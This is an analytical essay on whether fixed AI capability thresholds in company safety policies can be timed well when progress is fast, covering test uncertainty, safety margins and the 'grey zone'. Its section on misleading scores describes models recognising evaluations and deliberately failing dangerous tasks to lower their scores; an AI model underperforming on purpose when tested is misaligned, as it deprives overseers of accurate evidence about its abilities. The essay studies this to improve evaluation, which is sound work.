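# Whether a fixed AI capability threshold can avoid coming too early or too late when progress is fast

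## What a capability threshold is and what it is meant to do

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a company or a government writes down in advance, together with what must happen once a model reaches it. Typical thresholds concern abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, or automating AI research. A developer can carry on as before until its model reaches the threshold, when it must have safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as filters against misuse or security against theft. If they are not ready, the developer has to wait until they are.

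Most of these thresholds are fixed, so the ability they specify stays the same however fast models improve. Critics doubt that a fixed threshold can be well timed when progress is fast, because models may reach it before anyone can show a danger, or when too little time is left to do anything about one.

### One threshold, piece by piece

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The general form is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer holds the model back until they are.

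In the example, X is help with making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and even fewer of them want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by looking at photographs of the work and diagnosing what went wrong. A model that could do the same would make that coaching available to any determined user.

A threshold has to define the ability carefully. Karnofsky's version is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. Changing any of those numbers would move the threshold. Companies define the ability differently. OpenAI's threshold, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*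 (2025), is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The current threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in both obtaining a weapon and deploying it. A model that helped only with the laboratory work could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

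A threshold also needs a test to show whether a model has reached it. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. A laboratory trial with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties comes closest, but it is expensive and slow. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat to learn where novices get stuck, then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most testing in 2024 consisted of simple tests that were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy biology exam is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but testers learn much less from a pass. They also have to try hard to draw out the model's best performance, since a different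 prompt or an extra tool can reveal an ability that a less thorough test missed. For these reasons, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting when tests suggest that the ability is near.

The example calls for two safeguards. The first must prevent users from getting the dangerous advice out of the model. A developer can try to do this by training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations, or removing the relevant knowledge, and a "red team" of hired attackers then tries to break the protection. The second must prevent outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away.

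Finally, a developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it, and so will probably have to pause development once warning signs appear. In principle, this delay gives the developer time to finish the safeguards, but only if the tests detect the warning signs early enough and the developer actually stops.

Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold sets how much danger may remain once safeguards are in place. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers applying a risk threshold after a model has crossed a capability threshold. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can know this number before training, but it is only a rough guide to what the model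 will be able to do.

### Where the idea came from

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was the first company to adopt such a policy, on 19 September 2023. It credited the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director, Chris Painter, dates the original formulation to early 2023. METR published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's announcement. In such a policy, a developer specifies what level of ability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would have to stop until those protections improve.

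Anthropic (2023) modelled its scheme on the US biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover existing pathogens, Anthropic's higher levels covered models that nobody had built. It therefore defined one level for its models at the time and one for the next step up in risk, and promised to write the tests for each further level before training models at the level below. It also promised to pause whenever it could build stronger models than it could protect. Anthropic (2026) said it had found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. A generation is the step from a developer's leading model to its clearly stronger successor.

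OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The first version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* is dated 17 May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more have since joined them.

Part of the appeal was that people who disagreed about AI could sign up to the same text. Those who expected dangerous abilities soon would get safeguards soon, while those who thought the danger remote or imaginary would have to do little more than some testing. METR acknowledged two weak points from the start. It was not sure anyone could build tests that reliably caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms, and a cautious company might stop while a careless one continued. For the second problem, METR suggested an exception: a developer could continue if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptably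 high, had run out of other ways to prevent it, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

### Where thresholds stand in late 2026

METR found twelve published policies when it compared them in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The dangers they mentioned most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

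The three companies that pioneered these thresholds have all revised their schemes. Anthropic still lists capability thresholds, but since a rewrite in February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe risks and, since April, lower "tracked" levels for significant ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High level of capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, which could open new ones. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches the High level, and while it is still in development if it reaches the Critical level.

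On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its upper threshold, Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The threshold was not the only cause, since a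 security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face had come to light in the same weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical level. The company had therefore acted more than three weeks before it reached that conclusion, as it should under a threshold with a safety margin, although Astra already existed by the time it acted.

Thresholds have also entered the law. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for their frontier models. The framework must cover the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. "Frontier models" ordinarily means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. Companies that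 sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, treats the company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and Europe.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering public bodies to check the results. The company, not the legislature, still decides how capable is too capable, but the law requires it to publish that decision and keep to it. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to meet this requirement and continues to base its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

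### Three jobs for one line

A threshold is meant to affect a company's decisions long before any model reaches it. Painter says that without one, company leaders tend to see the teams that build models as essential, and security and safety as pleasant extras. Once the company has promised not to pass a threshold without specified protections, those leaders can see that unfinished security work might delay their next model, and they hire accordingly. Anthropic reports the same effect. To meet its policy, it developed filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it turned on the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Painter and Anthropic both have a stake in the idea, but the existence of the filters is some evidence for their claim.

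The second job of a threshold is to protect the public in time, which means safeguards must be working before a dangerous model is in use or could be stolen. This depends on two delays. The first is lead time, the time needed to get safeguards working after a threshold is triggered. The second is the evaluation interval, the time between full rounds of capability tests, during which a model can cross a threshold unnoticed. Google DeepMind tries to cover the second delay with alert thresholds, which are lower triggers designed to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

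Finally, a threshold is meant to give outsiders a common point at which to act. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too. Some protections, such as security against the most capable states, are probably beyond any single company, so much depended on others acting. By Anthropic's own assessment, this largely failed, partly because the company was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

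These jobs call for thresholds at different levels of capability. Comparing those levels also requires a way to relate capability to calendar time, and the usual measure is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The time horizon doesn't directly measure skill in biology, but it can be used to describe how quickly models in general are approaching a given level.

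The exact level of a threshold matters least when its purpose is to make a company prepare. The company's leaders must expect to reach the threshold and believe that it will bind them when they do. If the purpose is protection, the threshold should be low enough that models reach it well before they become dangerous, leaving time to notice the crossing and finish the safeguards. Persuading outsiders requires a higher threshold, because a government asked to restrain an industry will want to see more than a worrying test score.

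In the example of the novice and the biological weapon, the threshold could be set where a model can answer examination questions about dangerous pathogens. The company would then have plenty of time to build safeguards, but the result would not convince any minister of the danger. The threshold could instead be set where novices succeed at the hard steps in a laboratory trial with the model and fail without it. That would convince almost anyone, but the model would already exist, possibly with millions of users. If the safeguards take nine months to build, the company would have to either withhold the model until they are ready or leave the public exposed.

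## The argument that a fixed line comes too early or too late

A threshold is badly timed if it leaves a company to choose between withholding a finished model for nine months and exposing the public to risk. Critics of fixed thresholds think fast progress makes this the normal case. A threshold comes too early if models reach it before anyone can show a danger, and too late if reaching it leaves too little time to get safeguards working. The same threshold can do both if the time for safeguards runs out before anyone can show the danger.

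### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can specify and test a threshold only by reference to abilities that they can describe now.
2. Tests place a model only within a wide band, and for much of that band they show neither that it is safe nor that it is dangerous.
3. Safeguards take time to build, and the frontier moves far in that time.
4. If a threshold fires before anyone can show danger, acting on it is costly, and the people who should act may ignore it.

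The conclusion is that no single fixed level is both early enough to protect people and late enough to justify the cost.

Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles every four months and that safeguards take a year to build. The threshold must then be three doublings below the dangerous level, at one eighth of it. A model with an eighth of the dangerous ability may look harmless. If the tests are also vague, nobody can prove that the danger is only a year away, and people will resist any request to stop work or spend heavily on protection. If the company waits for better evidence, it will have less than the year it needs to build the safeguards. A usable threshold therefore exists only if convincing evidence is available at least a year before the danger.

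A fixed threshold has this problem only if tests are vague, safeguards take a long time to put in place, and people object to acting early, all at once. If tests were exact, a company could show a regulator that its model was three doublings short of the dangerous level and work out how many months remained. If safeguards could be put in place overnight, everyone could wait for proof of danger. And if nobody minded acting early, the company could set the threshold so low that its exact timing hardly mattered. Part of the argument therefore depends on what companies and governments will tolerate, which is political and could change.

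The premise about describable abilities matters less, because the conclusion would hold without it. Even a perfectly described danger could be hard to test for and quick to arrive. The premise adds the possibility that a threshold was in the wrong place from the start.

### How Karnofsky came to doubt the "risk line"

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design these policies, now accepts much of this argument. In February 2026, when Anthropic published its rewritten policy, he wrote that it had been "a mistake to imagine that there was a single 'risk line'". He and others had pictured a point early enough to stop companies from putting the public at significant risk, yet late enough that a campaign for worldwide action could realistically succeed. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and, according to GovAI, led the rewrite, so he was also defending his own decision.

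METR's 2023 exception for companies with less cautious competitors reflects the original hope. It let these companies carry on if they admitted that their work was no longer safe, which only makes sense if a company can at some point know that its models are dangerous and say so convincingly. Karnofsky now thinks the wording was based on overestimates of how much tests would reveal and how willing politicians would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe.

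Karnofsky's main evidence is Anthropic's experience after it turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after much further work, including a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this period a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He thinks a company is unlikely to be able to convince anyone else that its models are dangerous soon after it first believes so itself.

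People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to require the company to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers once models reached the next thresholds. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He also expected the company to reach the thresholds while still in the grey zone, before the evidence was clear, so a pause would look like crying wolf and would mostly encourage its competitors.

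Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and, Karnofsky thought, would have done the public little visible good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short, although he does not believe that the company made unreasonable calls. An early line can therefore fail without anyone openly defying it, if assessors keep finding that no model has reached it.

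This argument comes from one company and mostly concerns one kind of danger. It also leaves out the influence that companies have, to some extent, over the point at which governments will listen. GovAI argues that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. A more persuasive campaign could reduce the evidence governments demand before they act, though it would not make the tests more precise.

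### Older forms of the dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that it is or will be harmful and still be able to change it. Collingridge thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov quotes Collingridge's summary in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time everyone sees the need, change has become slow and expensive.

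Collingridge's account only partly fits AI thresholds. In his account, nobody foresees the harm while there is still time. People who write AI thresholds must have foreseen it, at least in outline, but they lack proof that a particular model can cause it. Time also runs out for a different reason. Collingridge had in mind technologies that become hard to change as they become entrenched, whereas an AI company can run out of time within months because the next model is ready before the safeguards are.

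Collingridge still saw hope for control, and argued for decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. On that view, whoever sets a threshold will probably put it in the wrong place, but the bigger problem is that they may find it hard to move afterwards. Karnofsky's experience supports this. He pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and many people saw the result as a broken promise. They had a point, because a threshold does little to restrain a company that can move it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

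The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than a hundred experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Karnofsky fears almost the opposite early mistake, in which governments dismiss a premature warning rather than act on it and get stuck with a bad rule.

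The same report also contains some evidence that acting early is possible. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through pre-release testing that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They still released the models, but added further safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. This is a limited counterexample to the idea that people will ignore an early line, because the companies could add these safeguards without giving up the release.

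There is also a saying, of uncertain origin, that one can respond to exponential growth only too early or too late. Saïd Business School's *What Covid-19 has taught us about exponential change* similarly observes that leaders who face such growth tend to act too late and then overshoot, because people expect change to be linear even when it multiplies. A threshold can help correct this bias, since people who know that they will underestimate growth can decide in advance when to act. But even a forecaster without the bias would have to persuade others to pay for safeguards a year before the danger, based on a forecast they may not trust.

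### Never, or not at this speed

Critics of fixed thresholds could mean that no fixed line can ever work, or only that none is likely to work at the current rate of progress. The stronger claim is hard to defend, because it would have to hold for every danger, every safeguard and every rate of progress. Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse are evidence against it. The company had them ready when it was no longer confident that the risk was low, so the threshold came early enough to provide protection, even though it failed to move governments. Once a safeguard is ready to switch on, its lead time is close to zero, and the threshold can be set close to the point of danger.

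Whether the weak claim is true depends on how vague the tests are, how long the safeguards take and how fast models improve. It can be true for one danger and false for another at the same company in the same year, because filters for a chatbot may be ready within months while protection against a foreign intelligence service may take years.

Karnofsky's remark supports only the weak claim. He no longer expects one line both to hold companies back in time and to rally everyone else. He still credits Anthropic's threshold with getting the filters built, and he thinks such targets work well when they are ambitious but achievable. He also says things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required.

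Another objection, that thresholds are arbitrary, is correct, but arbitrariness does much less harm than bad timing. Nobody can explain why the novice in Karnofsky's weapons example needs a 10 percent chance of success and not 8 percent. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is just as arbitrary, but it is still useful because drivers know it, the police can check speeds against it, and little goes wrong if the ideal figure was 47. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, though two in a billion would hardly be a different kind of risk.

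A mistimed threshold is like a speed-limit sign placed just after a sharp bend. The limit may be right, but drivers need to see the sign while they can still brake, and the faster they drive, the farther before the bend it has to stand.

Fast progress makes small arbitrary choices about where to set the threshold matter less. If an ability doubles every four months, a threshold set 20 percent too high is reached only about a month late. A larger error matters more. If safeguards need a year, the threshold should be an eighth of the dangerous level, and setting it at the dangerous level leaves no time to prepare them.

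### Whether a threshold has to describe today's models

The premise that people can specify a threshold only through abilities they can now describe fits some thresholds much better than others, and it best fits those defined relative to current models. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a government had demanded safeguards for any AI "somewhat beyond current systems", and taken this to mean AI that could complete programming tasks twice as long as AI agents could then reliably complete. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the length they could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes to about half an hour within a year. At that rate, models would have passed the threshold in less than eight months, whether or not the ability to complete a twenty-minute task had anything to do with danger. Doubling the threshold again would have delayed this by less than another eight months.

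"Current" could also mean whatever exists on the day of the test. The threshold would then move with the frontier, and only an unusually large jump in capability would cross it. Koessler and colleagues point out that an official British definition of frontier AI first referred to "today's most advanced models" and later to "the most advanced models", so it too now changes as models improve.

Developers can keep a threshold's baseline from changing as models improve by choosing a period that has already ended. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. GovAI reports that Anthropic's new threshold for automated AI research refers to the pace of progress between 2018 and 2024. Both comparisons still require someone to measure the difference.

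A threshold can also become outdated when the quantity it measures stops tracking capability. The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended using this number only as a first filter. Since then, more of the improvement in models has come from what developers do after pre-training, the initial phase of training, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the measurement of pre-training as a good example of how a stand-in for capability can go wrong.

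Abilities also arrive in an order people do not expect. Late in 2025, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Someone who planned to treat counting as an early warning of the harder skills would have waited too long. Anthropic's old policy set out safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. GovAI reports that the new policy does so only for the next level and treats anything more as "overly rigid".

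*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold based on the rate of AI progress rather than on any specific ability, on the grounds that faster progress, whatever its cause, could raise several risks at once, including those from weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody would need to predict what the next models could do. However, the rate can only be measured from existing models, so by the time a new model shows that progress has sped up, its developer can already use it to help build the next one.

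The clearest exceptions to the premise are thresholds that specify a harm. Karnofsky's example describes a person, a budget, a period of six months and a weapon, and its meaning does not depend on language models. Koessler and colleagues discuss limits on risk, such as a cap on how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. British nuclear regulation already uses such limits. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Those figures can stay the same when engineers design a new reactor.

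For AI, though, estimates of risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then working out which AI abilities would push risk above that level, and basing decisions mainly on those abilities. But the people who choose the abilities and write the tests rely on what they know about today's models and attackers.

The definition of a harm can therefore stay the same for decades while the test for it goes out of date within a year or two. Once every new model can answer a test's questions, the test no longer separates weak models from strong ones. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use, and that models now more often recognise when they are being tested. A company can replace an outdated test and keep the same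 threshold, but someone then has to judge whether passing the new test means the same as passing the old one. Under most current policies, the company whose model is about to take the test makes that judgment.

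## Uncertain tests and the margin they require

A company can choose a sensible test, run it honestly and still not know whether its model has reached a threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model could help someone do and the test score is only an indirect measure of that. The less reliable the measure, the larger the margin for error the company has to leave.

### How a score can mislead

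Testers may fail to get a model's best work out of it. Drawing out that work, which they call elicitation, is slow. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software through which it uses tools, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on every task in a larger set and check whether it cheated or ran short of computing budget. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

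The repeated runs matter because models are erratic. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. A tester who allowed one attempt per task could have counted anywhere from four to fourteen successes. When a model solves a task one time in five, a single attempt misses that ability 80 percent of the time and six attempts miss it 26 percent of the time, but a patient attacker can make a hundred attempts.

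Most tests also measure a stand-in for the ability that matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of test results, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from public tests with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of about five doublings. Some of that gap may come from Naam's method, which converts one index into another.

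Stand-in tests can also understate what AI agents can do. Cotra notes that agents had already written a C compiler and ported a large computer game, work that would take people weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured time horizons. The instructions for those jobs were unusually precise. A threshold set on test scores could therefore come too early for messy work and too late for work with exact instructions.

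Models also outgrow tests. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The best model scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and the small differences between leading models may be due to chance. Testers call such a test saturated. A high score on it sets a lower bound on a model's ability but doesn't show how much better the model might be.

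Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report* found is happening more often. Suppose a model can complete 60 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises half of those as tests and deliberately fails them. It will score 30 percent. Repeating the test won't correct this, because the error lowers the score every time. Weak elicitation has the same effect, so a company that averages many runs may get a very steady score that is much too low.

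### Misses and false alarms

A safety margin is the gap a company deliberately leaves between the capability level that triggers action and the level it considers dangerous. Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. The quoted phrase describes a margin but does not specify its size.

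Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 64 hours, and 95 percent of test results fall within a factor of four of the true horizon. If the errors, measured in doublings, follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about one doubling. Now consider two models, one with a true horizon of 64 hours and the other with a true horizon of 16 hours, two doublings below the danger point. It would be a miss if the company failed to act on the first model, and a false alarm if it acted on the second.

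| Company acts at a measured time horizon of | Chance of missing the 64-hour model | Chance of a false alarm on the 16-hour model |
|---|---|---|
| 64 hours (no margin) | 50% | 2% |
| 32 hours | 16% | 16% |
| 16 hours | 2% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.1% | 84% |

Without a margin, the company misses the dangerous model half the time. A wide margin prevents almost all of these misses, but if the ability doubles every four months, the company usually acts eight months before a model becomes dangerous.

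The right margin depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. If the two models are equally common, lowering the trigger from 32 hours to 16 is worthwhile once a miss is about two and a half times as harmful, and lowering it further to 8 hours is worthwhile once a miss is about sixteen times as harmful. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, sixteen looks like a low estimate, so a company that takes the danger seriously should expect many false alarms.

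This margin is added to the distance needed for lead time. If safeguards take a year, the threshold already has to be three doublings below the dangerous level, at 8 hours. Allowing for the test's uncertainty lowers it by two more doublings, to 2 hours, which models would reach twenty months before the dangerous level. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes by METR's measure. A company using this rule would have had to act then, when the model's time horizon was about one twenty-eighth of the dangerous level.

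A more accurate test can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, which moving the trigger cannot do. If 95 percent of results fell within a factor of two of the true value, a trigger at 32 hours would miss the dangerous model and raise a false alarm on the safer one only 2 percent of the time each.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic had to choose a margin before it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be released with the ordinary safeguards. But the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon, and the company expected a future model to approach or cross the threshold soon.

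After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model the stronger safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to need several rounds of corrections.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including some about acquiring a virus. When experts tried to get dangerous help from it, the sessions were more worrying than before, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same period, also improved but did not come near the threshold.

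Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold when it released the model under ASL-3 in May 2025. It was still investigating whether the safeguards were necessary and said that it might remove them if they were not. It had ruled out only the need for the next level up, ASL-4. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can’t rule it out".

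Switching on the safeguards was a fairly small burden. The filters blocked a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. They needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic introduced or extended more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the large weights file and staff would be more likely to notice.

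Part of the doubt came from how the threshold was defined. A footnote in Anthropic's report defines it as significant help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying these weapons, but the main text describes people who use a model to create or obtain them *and* deploy them. A model that helped only with production would meet the footnote's definition but not the main text's description, and more accurate tests would not settle whether it had crossed the threshold.

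The question was still open nine months later, as Karnofsky has described. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

### The zone of ambiguity

In some cases, tests can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Karnofsky calls this range the "grey zone", and Anthropic calls it the "zone of ambiguity". It exists because the evidence that could reassure people differs from the evidence that could alarm them. Failing an easy exam is enough to suggest that a model is little use to an attacker, but only a realistic trial with novices could show that a model is dangerous.

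The policy's threshold is a single level of capability somewhere in this range, and nobody can observe a model crossing it. People can observe when developers are no longer able to show that a model is safe and, perhaps much later, when someone demonstrates that it is dangerous. A company that promises to act unless it can show that its model is safe will act at the first point, while a government that requires proof of danger will act at the second. The two can therefore act a year apart even if they agree on the exact wording of the threshold.

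For biological weapons, the zone lasted at least nine months, during which METR published measurements of four newer Claude models. For cyberattacks, it can be much shorter. OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level to concluding that it had. One likely reason is that testers can check whether a model can break into real software, but have to use a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen.

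Anthropic also observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model approaches it. An easy test quickly clears a model that is far below the threshold, but the result matters more for a model close to it, and the longer testing can make a release date hard to meet.

### How wide the measurements are

METR's time horizons show how large the purely statistical part of the uncertainty can be. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve is

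log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. Estimating the horizon accurately requires tasks both shorter and longer than it. If the model solves nearly every task, the results show only that its horizon is longer than the tasks METR has.

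METR (2026) stresses that time horizons are imprecise and that readers should take its error bars literally. The table gives its figures for three Anthropic models and shows the width of each error bar in months of progress, at one doubling every four months.

| Model | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Width in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 | 14 |
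| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 2.7 | 11 |

When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

A cautious company would compare the top of the interval with the dangerous level. If that level were 64 hours, Opus 4.6 would fail the check because its interval reaches 66 hours. Mythos Preview is a stronger model but would pass, because its interval reaches only 55 hours. A rule that produces this result is responding mostly to noise.

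The noise comes largely from having so few long tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. Estimates for earlier models had the same problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025.

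The intervals also leave some errors out. METR measures how long a task takes by timing people, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29 percent of the tasks have no usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

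The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. An error that makes every model look twice as capable does not change how fast models appear to improve. People therefore know the speed of progress much better than the capability of any one model, which is what a fixed threshold depends on.

### Running out of tests that models fail

To show that its model is below a threshold, a company needs tasks the model cannot do, and these are becoming scarce. Lee reports that the longest tasks in METR's set took people about 30 hours. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. With about four attempts per task, which Nguyen and Fithian say is usual, fifty such tasks would cost at least $1.6 million.

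That is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for the companies whose models it measures. People and time are harder to find. A 160-hour task takes four weeks of full-time work, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs to do one.

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours and thought her colleagues at METR might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure it. She also doubted whether very long tasks should be measured as single tasks. Debugging one program is hard to divide, but a month-long project usually breaks down into shorter jobs, and a model that can do each of those might complete the whole project without any greater ability.

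When a model scores too high for tests to show its limits, companies have to rely on judgment. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of Anthropic's automated tests for doing AI research, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level colleague working remotely, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders can't check that answer as they could a test score.

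### Whether better tests would close the gap

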